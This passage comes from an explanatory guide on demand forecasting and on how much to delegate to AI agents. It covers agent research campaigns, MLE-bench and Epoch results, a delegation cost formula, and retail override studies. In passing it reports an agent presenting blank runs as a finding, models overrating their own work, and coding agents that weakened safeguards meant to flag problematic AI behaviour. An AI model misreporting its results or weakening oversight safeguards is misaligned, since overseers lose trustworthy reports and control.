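People also held the search back at times. In the second week, the researcher still had to approve each official submission, and the agents waited until a candidate looked clearly better. They used only one official evaluation in a week without progress. On day 21, the researcher told the system to use both daily evaluations, and the number of official results per day doubled. The share of hopeful entries that set a new best stayed about the same (10 of 15 before the change and 13 of 21 after), though the later gains were smaller.

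The system kept following some instructions but needed repeated reminders of others. The researcher gave six operational rules, such as where to store the system's files and not to submit anything without a request, and never had to repeat them. Software can check whether it has followed such rules. But the researcher asked the system 14 times to use its idle processors, including four times after the supervising agent had built a job queue for this purpose. The researcher also sent about 13 messages asking it to keep exploring after a local success. These requests required the system to judge where more effort would be useful, which it didn't learn to do.

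The agents did not need constant attention. About three quarters of the search's running time fell in stretches of more than six hours without a message. During the longest, about 21 hours, the agents combined four refinements into an entry that raised the best official score by 0.0067.

This record is detailed, but it comes from one campaign, and nobody ran the same search without the researcher, so we don't know whether the agents would have noticed the stuck metric themselves a few days later. The team also evaluated its own system and classified the messages itself. Its members had little experience of modelling cells, so their useful contributions were mostly judgements about evidence rather than biology, such as noticing a suspicious zero. An experienced biologist might have contributed something quite different.

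### Other records from 2026

Few teams have published a full account of when people intervened in automated research, but three others did so in 2026. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents to study the surfaces of copper–zinc alloys. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent designed networks for image recognition. In *Pando* (2026), an agent improved tools for working out how other AI models make decisions.

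| Record | Length | Human interventions | What people mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 34 days | 178 | Changed the software, checked progress, decided on submissions |
| Fei and colleagues | About 2 weeks | 16 | Approved major decisions |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | About 10 weeks | 9 | Changed the instructions, the tools or the size of the problem |
| *Pando* | 25.5 hours | 22 | Restarted the agent, enforced record-keeping, gave permissions |

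The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues included every request for a status update, but the records show some of the same patterns. In Fei and colleagues' project, people made four technical corrections, such as how to restart a failed calculation. The system stored each one as a reusable instruction, and none of the problems recurred. Nine of the remaining interventions were approvals at major decision points. As in the cell campaign, people had to state each technical rule only once but were still needed for strategic decisions.

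Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had trouble abandoning an approach that had stopped working. It tested one idea at a time and kept only those that improved the score. After 13 ideas, progress slowed sharply, and only 6 of the next 29 improved the score, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. People then gave the agent access to research papers and permission to make larger changes to the code. The share of ideas that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%.

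Because the agent received the papers and the new permission together, it's unclear from the record which of them mattered. More freedom also didn't solve the problem permanently. Late in the project, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, but then proposed another variation on the current one.

The same project shows that a good score may hold only for the dataset and network on which it was measured. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on a simple dataset but raised it by 0.77 points for a larger network on a harder dataset. When the problem changed, the agent kept its old settings and started rechecking them only after people told it to.

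*Pando* is evidence against giving people too much credit. The agent made nine breakthroughs, and no human message had pointed it towards any of them. The most useful message was a general encouragement to try radical approaches, which got the agent to stop making small adjustments, but the agent thought of the successful approach itself. A timer that sent the same encouragement after every ten failed ideas might have worked just as well.

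None of these projects had a comparison run without people. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They asked an agent to create difficult but fair tests for other AI agents, so a low score for the agents taking the test was a good result. After five rounds, they split one project into two copies. In one, the agent continued alone, and in the other, a person advised it on its revisions. The advised agent ended up with the harder test, but this result comes from a single split and a test of only ten tasks.

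The researchers also varied the initial instructions. With no human direction, the score was 90. A one-sentence brief lowered it only to 84.4, while detailed instructions and a selection of sources lowered it to 43.5 in a test on the same subject. Short messages may have been enough in the cell campaign because the organisers had already defined the goal and the score. When the agent also has to decide what to make, people apparently need to explain much more.

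Steering may matter most when a project is stuck. In *PaperClaw* (2026), an autonomous research paper and a human-guided one both scored 7.0 overall, while another autonomous draft that stalled before producing any results scored 3.0. In one case in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), scripted advice aimed at the weakest point of an experiment led to a score of 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the fully automatic version. These are individual cases, and the two tied PaperClaw papers covered different topics, so they show only that the benefit can range from nothing to a lot.

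Software can also take over some of the work of questioning the evidence. In Fei and colleagues' system, the draft paper attributed opposite effects on two alloy surfaces to the surfaces' shape, but a separate auditing agent found that one surface also had more molecules attached. Further calculations overturned the claim. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses reviewer agents to compare results across experiments before the system decides what to try next. Detecting a metric that is always zero is much simpler than either task.

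### What the tool should show and remember

The shop's tool can check for stuck metrics automatically. If it combines several measures into one score, it should list each separately and flag any that haven't changed over, say, the last 20 trials. It should also show the raw quantity behind any measure that has a threshold or a cap. Someone still needs to decide whether a constant value is a problem, because some measures, such as a count of forecasts below zero, should stay at zero.

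The tool should also compare its local score with results in the shop. Each evening it can check every candidate model's forecast against the day's sales, but the shop can see the waste and empty shelves from only one set of orders, so these true results are scarce, like the official scores in the challenge. For each change to the model, the tool can record the predicted and actual improvement. If three changes in a row lower the validation error but the shop throws away just as much food, the tool should stop searching for small gains and look for what the validation score leaves out. In the cell campaign, the early warning was that local gains were about six times as large as official ones.

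To protect itself against the winner's curse, the shop can set aside some recent weeks that the search never uses. It should test the current model and the proposed replacement on these weeks just before switching. Once the shop has used these weeks to choose between many models, they are no longer a fair test, and it needs new ones.

A manager who checks the search once a day needs to see quickly what happened in between. *Atlas* (2026), a tool for researchers returning after a long autonomous run, focuses on which decisions mattered and how they shaped the result. *AdaLens* (2026) displays a running data analysis as a storyline and lets users redirect the work at the point they are viewing. Its users gave it an average usability score of 87.08 out of 100, but that score doesn't measure the quality of their analyses. The shop might need only a short list of the changes the search kept, the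 directions it abandoned and any results that contradicted the local score.

Finally, the tool should record the manager's requests. It can immediately store a checkable instruction, such as never testing a new model in the week before Christmas, as a rule. If the manager makes a vaguer request for the third time, the tool can suggest a rule that might satisfy it. For example, if the request is for more variety, the tool could reserve every fifth trial for a different type of model. Wang and colleagues also recommend giving new approaches time for tuning before they compete with the current best, because their own new approaches had to beat a month of refinements almost immediately. The job queue for idle processors suggests that such a rule may not be enough. If the manager still repeats the request, the rule probably doesn't address the underlying concern, and the tool should ask what the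 manager wants to change.

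## Deciding how much to hand to an AI agent

A manager takes on a lot of work by stating the goal, recording when each column becomes known, suggesting how much history to use and checking the search every morning. The shop's owner could reasonably ask whether an agent should do the whole job, from cleaning the till records to placing the nightly order.

### The case for handing over everything

The best argument for full automation is that few shops could hire a top data scientist, so an agent only has to do better than the realistic alternative, which is a manager with a spreadsheet or no model at all. In the AgentDS competition, three agents with ten minutes per task scored above the median team. Language models working alone have done worse at tuning than classical optimizers, but an agent can call one of those optimizers.

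People's contributions may also go out of date. Careful instructions written for this year's agent may make next year's agent perform worse. Working on the forecast also takes the manager's time away from customers.

How far this argument holds depends on how well agents work without help, and on whether the tests used to measure this resemble the shop's problem.

### Seven tasks out of twelve

Researchers were comparing automated tools with people before agents existed. In *Can AutoML outperform humans?*, Hanussek, Blohm and Kintz (2020) ran four AutoML tools on 12 popular tasks from OpenML, a website where people share datasets and compare their models. They used the best result on the site's leaderboard that did not mention AutoML as the human score. At least one tool equalled or beat that score on 7 of the 12 tasks.

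Three of the seven were easy tasks on which both people and tools had perfect scores. The other four were regression tasks, which had attracted little interest. Users had submitted only 377 runs for all six regression tasks, compared with more than 1.8 million for the six classification tasks. On the three harder classification tasks, the tools lost every time, though by less than 1%. *AutonoML* (2020) points out that without the three perfect scores, AutoML failed to beat people on five of the remaining nine tasks.

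Both counts set a high standard for the tools, because the human score was the best of many people's attempts. A business that came within 1% of that score after a few hours of computing would have good reason to be pleased.

Hanussek and colleagues also tried the tools on more than 300,000 rows of data about damage events from one of their own projects. The average error was 25% lower than that of the model the team had built earlier by conventional methods. But data scientists had first cleaned the data, which had been too poor for the tools to use.

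### MLE-bench and its medals

Agents can attempt the beginning too. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of whether they succeed, uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The agent receives each contest's description and data. In the original experiments, it had up to 24 hours to write code, train models and submit its predictions. A program then scores the predictions on held-back data and calculates where they would have ranked on the contest's final leaderboard.

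The agent earns a medal if it reaches Kaggle's threshold, which depends on the number of teams in the contest. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% if there were fewer than 250 teams, in the top 100 if there were 250 to 999, and in the top 10% if there were more. An agent that would have come 80th out of 200 teams gets a medal, so a medal doesn't mean that it beat the best people. Winning one in most of the 75 contests is still hard, since only nine people had ever won medals in that many.

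In 2024, the best agent, which ran OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the contests. Agents often failed to submit a valid file, even though they could check the format beforehand, and some ran commands that overloaded their own machine. By early 2026, the best system won medals in over 60% (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*). *ScienceFlow* (2026) reached 70.2% in August, and *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 78.2% in October, the highest figure so far. The latter system lets two agents take turns on the same files, and it needed a quarter of ScienceFlow's time.

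The shop may not need one of the largest models. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 35 billion parameters extra training on this kind of work. The model's medal rate on MLE-bench's 22 easier contests rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

Li and colleagues also found evidence that human guidance goes out of date. An agent consists of a model and a program around it, often called a harness, which manages the model's tools, memory and order of work. The researchers compared the standard harness from DeepSeek, the model's developer, with three that specialists had designed for machine-learning contests. They ran all four with an older and a newer DeepSeek model on 16 of the contests:

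| Harness | Hours per contest | Medals with the older model | Medals with the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's standard harness | 6 | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| ScienceFlow | 24 | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 | 6.3% | 37.5% |

With the older model, two of the three specialist designs helped. With the newer one, all three did worse than the standard harness, despite having two to four times as much time. The comparison covered only sixteen contests, and the researchers had switched off the specialist systems' stores of contest knowledge to make it fair. Even so, a company that paid for elaborate agent instructions in spring might have got better results in autumn by deleting them and using the newer model with a standard harness.

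Knowledge about the problem seems to last longer. Jin and colleagues had an agent read the winners' code and write-ups from 148 contests and turn them into written advice. They tested the advice on 12 other contests, none of which could have influenced the sources. It more than doubled an agent's average normalized score and also helped when the agent used a stronger model. However, the advice included general tips on debugging and improving a solution, and these helped too, so it is too simple to say that only instructions about working methods go out of date.

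### What a medal leaves out

Before a Kaggle contest opens, the organisers have done much of the work that the shop finds difficult. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their contests come with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and a clear measure of success. They note that in real research, finding the right data and measure is often part of the problem. A medal is evidence that an agent can build a good model for a target somebody else has chosen, but it is little evidence that the agent would have noticed that sales are not the same as demand.

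Contests also provide quick feedback, because the agent can get a validation score for every new idea it tries. The shop can score ideas on its old records too, but it has to wait months to learn whether fuller shelves bring customers back.

Another problem is that the winning solutions to these past contests are public. To look for signs that agents were remembering them, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make the contests hard to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. That is reassuring about GPT-4o but not about later systems, some of which search the web or consult a library of old solutions while they work. Jin and colleagues point out that such a system could find the winners' own account of the contest it is trying to solve. Excluding the contest by name may not prevent this, because a later contest in the same series can reuse the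 winning code.

After people raised such concerns, the maintainers of MLE-bench's leaderboard paused new submissions. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, a GitHub post by would-be entrant warlockee (2026), refers to a notice of the pause dated 24 April. Without common rules on what an agent may look up, a gap of a few points between two systems means little. But the overall rise in scores is too large to dismiss. Li and colleagues gave their agents no extra knowledge of the contests at the start, so a library of old solutions can't explain their 78.2%, though the underlying models may have been trained on some of those solutions.

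### People and agents with equal time

Comparing agents with Kaggle's leaderboards is unfair to both sides. The human teams often had weeks or months while the agents had a day, but the agents could use methods invented after the contest.

The independent evaluator METR removed both differences in RE-Bench, which it published in November 2024. The benchmark has seven open-ended research tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors. METR gave the same tasks to agents and to 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and they scored twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

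Those agents used models from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but whether agents or people do better can still depend on the time limit. Those agents quickly found a decent solution but gained less than people from additional time. Something similar still happened in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the average length of an agent's responses fell by 30% to 45% between the first two hours and hours three to five, while its improvements became smaller. There may have been less left to improve, but handing over to a different agent with a fresh memory helped, and no person had to step in. The alternating pairs won medals in 3.3 percentage points more contests, on average, than the better agent of each pair working alone.

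METR has since begun estimating the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which agents fail half the time. As of late 2026, some of the most useful evidence comes from organisations that assign their own work to agents and record the results.

### Agents on real work

One of these records is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published on 18 November. It estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

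| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but the researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. The company estimates that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If these were the only two types of task, and researchers raised the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents did not improve. If researchers instead gave better agents harder work, the figures could understate the agents' improvement.

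The gap between 79% and 25% matters more to the shop than the average. Its cause is unclear, but one possibility is that a failing training run often produces visible warning signs, while code that serves many users can fail in ways no single test reveals.

An agent can be valuable even if it fails more often than it succeeds. In a hypothetical survey, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

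The research organisation Epoch AI asks the stricter question of whether an agent's work would be acceptable from an employee. Its staff turned their regular tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, into tests and graded the results against the standards they apply to one another. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work the two models produced or sent it back for revision, and Hong and colleagues stress that the score doesn't mean agents can do 65% of the job. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

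In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. The error would be easy to miss, and anyone who read only the summary would have been misled.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a business choosing between them by benchmark scores would have missed this difference. The models also tended to rate their own work above better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent be the only judge of its results.

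Epoch's staff write for publication, so their standard may be higher than a shop needs for much of its work. A shop can use an ugly chart, for example. But the agents failed at planning, interpretation and judgement, and Kaggle's organisers largely take care of these before a contest starts. This probably explains much of why agents can win medals in 78% of contests but complete no research task well enough for Epoch to accept the result as it stands.

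### Four questions before delegating

No single success rate can tell the shop what to delegate. Suppose a task would take a person $h$ hours. The agent does it acceptably with probability $p$, and somebody spends $c$ hours checking the result. If the check finds a failure, the person does the task from scratch. The check misses a share $m$ of the failures, and each of those causes damage worth $L$ hours of work. Delegating saves time on average if

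$$c + (1-p)\big[(1-m)h + mL\big] < h$$

If the check is perfect, this simplifies to $c < ph$. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, delegation saves time as long as checking takes less than 83 minutes. This helps explain why researchers value agents that fail more than half the time.

Checks rarely catch every failure. If this one takes half an hour and misses one failure in ten, delegation is worthwhile only if a missed failure wastes less than about 19 hours of work. At a success rate of 79%, the limit rises to about 92 hours. The formula assumes that people never make mistakes, which biases the comparison against the agent. It also leaves out the agent's price, which can be high. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

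The shop won't know these numbers exactly, but it can get a rough idea of them by asking four questions about each step.

**How fast and accurate is the feedback?** An agent that can test its work against reality within minutes will correct many of its own mistakes, which raises $p$. But fast feedback does harm if it is misleading, as strawberry sales figures are on sold-out days.

**How much damage can an error do?** That depends on its size and how long it lasts. A bad model that wastes £40 of milk a day costs £80 if someone stops it after two days, and £14,600 if it runs for a year.

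**Are the needed facts written down?** An agent can use a roadworks calendar or a nursing textbook, but not what a person can tell by feeling a melon. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that writing down what has worked before can help a lot, so the shop can sometimes supply the missing facts in an afternoon.

**Would a person notice a failure?** Running the agent several times and comparing the answers is not enough, because every run can make the same mistake. In *A Design Space for Data Agents*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed a contest in which agents answered questions from folders of tables, documents and videos. The winning system chose its tables by repeated voting. In 5 of the 33 tasks examined, it left out a table that the reference solution used, and in two of these the missing table received no votes in five rounds. An agent can also make failures harder to notice. According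 to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

If all four questions have good answers, the agent can take over the step completely. If only the third answer is bad, someone should supply the missing facts before the agent starts. If feedback is slow or false, the agent can still do the work, but a person should decide what counts as success. A person should keep any step where errors would do serious harm and nobody would notice them, however high the agent's benchmark score, because $L$ and $m$ are then both large and the formula multiplies them.

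### Milk orders and hospital care

The shop's forecast for everyday products and the hospital algorithm that chose patients for extra care are both ordinary prediction problems with plenty of past data. An agent could probably produce a good validation score for either. The four questions separate them:

| Question | Daily milk orders | Choosing patients for extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and true feedback? | Yes, by the next evening, except on sold-out days | No, costs take a year to arrive and understate some patients' illness |
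| Costly errors? | Some waste or a few disappointed customers | Sick patients miss care |
| Facts written down? | Mostly, in the till records and calendars | Only partly, because people who rarely see a doctor may have no diagnosis |
| Would someone notice? | Yes, staff see the full bins and empty shelves | Probably not, because the cost predictions looked accurate |

For milk, the owner can hand over nearly everything: cleaning the records, creating features, choosing and retraining the model, and placing orders up to a limit, such as twice the usual amount. Asking the manager to approve each model would take more time than it saved. Before the owner hands over products that often sell out, staff need to start recording when the shelf becomes empty. The agent can then estimate how much more the shop would have sold, which makes the feedback much more accurate.

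At the hospital, people should choose the target and find out what each column means, because mistakes there are serious and hard to see. The four questions have good answers for much of the remaining work, though not for the pipeline as a whole. An agent can join the insurance claims to the medical records, and a programmer can check a sample of the joined rows. The agent can also list the patients who would gain or lose a place if the target changed from costs to chronic conditions. Doctors who read that list might have noticed the problem with costs as the target before the hospital used the algorithm on anyone.

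These answers will change as agents improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The shop could keep a list of the steps it has not handed over and try each one again when a new model comes out. Twenty good results are plenty for a milk forecast, but the shop should not rely on so few where errors are expensive. The true failure rate could still be as high as 17% after 20 attempts without a failure, and as high as 6% after 60.

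## Letting people override predictions in use

Even if the owner hands the milk order over to software, the manager can usually still change tonight's figure. This is an override, whether the manager replaces the order itself or changes a number that the software uses to calculate it. *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021) cites surveys suggesting that such judgement plays a part in over a third of companies' forecasts. Retail is a good place to study whether overrides help, because researchers have run large experiments there with real products.

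### New products and established ones

In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) studied a large consumer-goods company's forecasts for 1,888 products sold through a Chinese online retailer. Software produced each forecast in six steps. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three groups. For 873 products, the software worked alone. For 746, planners could intervene at the two main steps, where the software set each region's share of demand and balanced the company's own forecast against the retailer's. For the remaining 269, planners could intervene at all six steps. The 15 planners each had more than four years' experience and could ask colleagues about promotions, marketing plans and supply problems.

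The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand:

| Products and horizon | Software alone | Planners at two steps | Planners at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

Full intervention halved the forecast error for established products 13 weeks ahead, but more than doubled it for new products both two and 13 weeks ahead. For established products two weeks ahead, intervening at two steps worked best. The paper's description of the 13-week measure is ambiguous. The figures may be forecasts divided by actual demand, in which case a perfect score would be 100% instead of 0. Full intervention would still be the best arrangement at 13 weeks for established products and the worst for new ones.

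Revilla and colleagues conclude that people help most when the horizon is long and uncertainty is low, and least when the horizon is short and uncertainty is high. This contradicts the common claim that people do better under uncertainty. The researchers suggest that people see patterns in noise and overreact to the latest sales, especially when a product has little history, while software can learn from related products. The experiment measured only the errors, so it did not test this explanation.

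The conclusion also depends on how the researchers defined uncertainty. They counted a product as highly uncertain if it had been on the market for less than six months. This is a reasonable measure of how little data the software has, but it doesn't measure whether conditions have changed. For example, a shampoo that has sold steadily for five years counts as low-uncertainty even in the middle of a pandemic.

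The experiment ran for 50 weeks, but the researchers analysed only the last one, in April 2020. The planners may have improved the long-range forecasts for established products because they understood how the pandemic was changing demand. That would support the idea that people help when conditions change, but we can't tell from one week of results. The study is still good evidence against assuming that people forecast better whenever data are scarce.

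### Changing a decision or changing a forecast

Two experiments on car parts seem to contradict each other. The first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), studied a retailer whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. Merchants, the staff responsible for the product range, could keep those products in place. The retailer followed the software in a random selection of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, raising it for products whose sales were still growing but lowering it for mature and declining ones.

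In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that an algorithm then used to make stocking decisions. This raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

One possible reason is that people know things about demand but are poor at turning that knowledge into a decision. Suppose the shop's software forecasts 60 sandwiches. An unsold sandwich costs £1 and a missed sale £2, so the software orders 62. The manager knows that a coach party will want ten more. If the manager raises the forecast to 70, the software orders 72. If the manager uses the same knowledge to set the order directly, they might choose 80 to be safe. If demand varies around 70 with a standard deviation of 5, the expected cost of waste and missed sales is about £5.50 for an order of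 72 and £10.10 for an order of 80.

An all-or-nothing override also discards the other information the software used. A merchant who keeps a product in a store completely rejects the recommendation to remove it. If the merchant instead raises the product's forecast by 15%, the software may still recommend removing it if the case for removal was strong.

However, the experiments differed in other ways too. The first covered only products that the software recommended removing, and most of these were probably past their growth stage, after which the merchants' overrides did harm. In the second, the algorithm added products to some stores and removed them from others. The software, the merchants' task and the comparison of profits also changed between the experiments. To find out whether adjusting inputs is better, a retailer would have to run a test that neither experiment included, randomly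 assigning similar products to no overrides, changes to the forecast or changes to the decision.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes another study, at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations in one product category. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the software when they probably shouldn't have, so only about one override in five was right. In another 10%, they accepted a recommendation that they could have improved. The managers made the right choice 53% of the time, but by these figures, accepting every recommendation would have been right about 80% of the time.

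Some of the managers' mistakes had little to do with forecasting. Independent store owners often wanted to hold less stock, and 37% of the overrides for their stores were downward, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. As a result, managers often left out products that would probably have sold. The manager may cut orders for the same reason if the shop's owner complains about waste but never about empty shelves.

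Changing inputs has its own risks. Sroginis studied planners at a British retailer who could add variables to the forecasting model, for example to represent a special event. They identified important variables, but inconsistently, and they added too many. This made their changes less effective than she had expected.

### Where the later experiment found its gains

Results varied widely between products around the 4.92% average. According to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix, the experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Ranked by gross margin earned in the previous year, the top tenth of products accounted for 66% of the net gain in profit, and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the adjustments reduced profit.

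Among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of those with above-average margins and 79% of the rest, so they barely favoured the valuable ones. They could have ignored thousands of products with almost no loss. The shop might sensibly start by inviting overrides only for the products that earn the most money.

The merchants' changes were especially helpful for the 521 products in their growth stage, where they cut the mean squared error by 61%. They hardly changed the error for established products as a whole. In the car-parts studies, then, people helped with newer products, whereas Revilla and colleagues found the opposite for consumer goods. A car part in its growth stage isn't necessarily as new as a product launched within the past six months. Merchants may also know how many cars of a certain model will soon be old enough to need the part, and nobody has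 a similar count for a new shampoo. This is only a guess, but it suggests asking what the manager knows about a new product instead of assuming that people have an advantage just because it is new.

For products from large suppliers, the adjustments increased profit, but the improvement in forecast error was small enough to be due to chance. An error of ten units can lose a lot of money on one product and almost none on another, so the shop should measure waste and missed sales as well as forecast errors.

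### Raising and lowering grocery forecasts

The shop is more like the grocer in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022). The study analysed 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. On average, the planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. Planners made large increases more often than large decreases, but the increases were often wrong and the decreases were generally more accurate.

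*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, adds that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved only half of those. They often corrected for the weather or a discount that the forecast already included, counting it twice.

The planners did better when they had information the software lacked, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans. Such information resembles Meehl's broken-leg cues. KLU puts the planners' chance of improving the forecast in these cases at more than 70%.

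A rule that the shop accepts all decreases and refuses all increases would be too simple. The planners chose which forecasts to change, and their large decreases may have been accurate because they made them only when they had a very good reason. If decreases became easier to get through, people might start making them for worse reasons. Decreases can also look more accurate than they are, because a smaller order limits sales. At the car-parts retailer, downward overrides made to please store owners were often wrong.

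### Following the software by the same amount every time

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025), participants in an online experiment forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights every time, whether or not they had valuable information. This increased their errors by 20% to 61%. People would do better to ignore the algorithm when they have important information and accept its forecast when they don't.

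For example, say the software forecasts 60 sandwiches and the manager thinks 40. A manager who always splits the difference will choose 50. That is too high if the manager knows that the office block is empty for a training day, and probably too low if 40 was only a hunch, because splitting the difference gives the manager's estimate the same weight in both cases.

Telling people on screen which inputs the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though its workings remained hidden. In another experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only to account for information it lacked reduced errors by 34%. These were online experiments with made-up products, so the gains in a real shop could be smaller. But listing "weather, discounts, holidays, last two years of sales" next to each forecast would take little effort and could prevent some of the double counting in the grocery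 study.

People's beliefs about the software also affect how much they override it. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to an AI forecasting system. Planners reacted more strongly to bad forecasts from a system described as AI than to equally bad forecasts from a traditional model, perhaps because they had expected more of the AI. They also made smaller changes to the forecasts as the software improved. A manager's overrides may therefore be unusually large in the weeks after the shop introduces a new tool, particularly if its early forecasts are poor.

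### Asking for the news instead of a new forecast

A tool can use a manager's knowledge without letting the manager make the final decision. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose one way to do this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. The tool asks the person how much the software should change its forecast to account for information that only the person has, rather than asking for a complete forecast. They call the answer a private information adjustment.

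The question matters because people are inconsistent. To make a complete forecast, the manager has to weigh up the weekday, the weather and recent sales, which the software already does well, and then add the effect of the coach party. Each part introduces random errors. A simplified calculation shows how much difference this can make. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the effect that only the manager knows about, and $n$ the standard deviation of the random errors in the manager's answer. If the software gives that answer the best possible weight, the remaining error variance is

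$$V = \frac{s^2 n^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

Suppose the manager's private information moves demand by 10 loaves in a typical case, so $s^2$ is 100. The manager's errors in judging this information have a variance of 25, and those in weighing up the ordinary data have a variance of 100. Without the manager, the error variance is 100. With a complete forecast from the manager, $n^2$ is 125 and the variance falls to 56. If the tool asks only for the adjustment, $n^2$ is 25 and the variance falls to 20, even though the manager has the same information in both cases.

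Ibrahim and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's random errors in using the ordinary data and shrinks with their errors in judging their private information. A perfectly consistent person would do equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions, though they have less practice than a shop manager.

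Sroginis found something similar in a laboratory experiment. When the software helped people split written information, such as news of a promotion, into parts, they made fewer and smaller changes, and their forecasts improved. In the shop's tool, the manager might enter "coach party, +10" and "roadworks, −5" on separate lines.

Some knowledge is hard to write down. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Flicker (2025) that turns a manager's forecasts into a range of possible demand, corrects it for the manager's usual biases and uses it to calculate the order. In eight experiments, some of which asked people to judge images or sounds, these orders did better than both the managers' own and those made by an algorithm alone. The method might suit the buyer who can feel that a crate of melons won't last, because the buyer would only have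 to estimate how many will sell.

The manager could also leave the size of the effect to the software. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) introduced Human-Guided Learning, in which the software learns how to weigh the person's input against its own predictions. The person only flags a special event, and the software estimates its effect (Walton College, *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*). In a related method, Integrative Judgment Learning, the person also estimates how strong the signal is.

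Brau and colleagues tested the methods in a laboratory experiment and a field study with more than 3 million events. Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than four established ways of using judgement: letting people adjust the forecast, correcting their forecasts statistically, averaging their forecasts with the software's, and giving their judgement to the model as another input. It performed about as well as Integrative Judgment Learning. This is encouraging, because ticking a box marked "coach party" takes a few seconds and gives people little chance to be too optimistic.

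The box works only for events that recur. After ten coach parties, the software can estimate the usual increase in sandwich sales, but the first time a water main bursts, it has no past cases to learn from, so the manager has to give a number.

### Keeping a log of overrides

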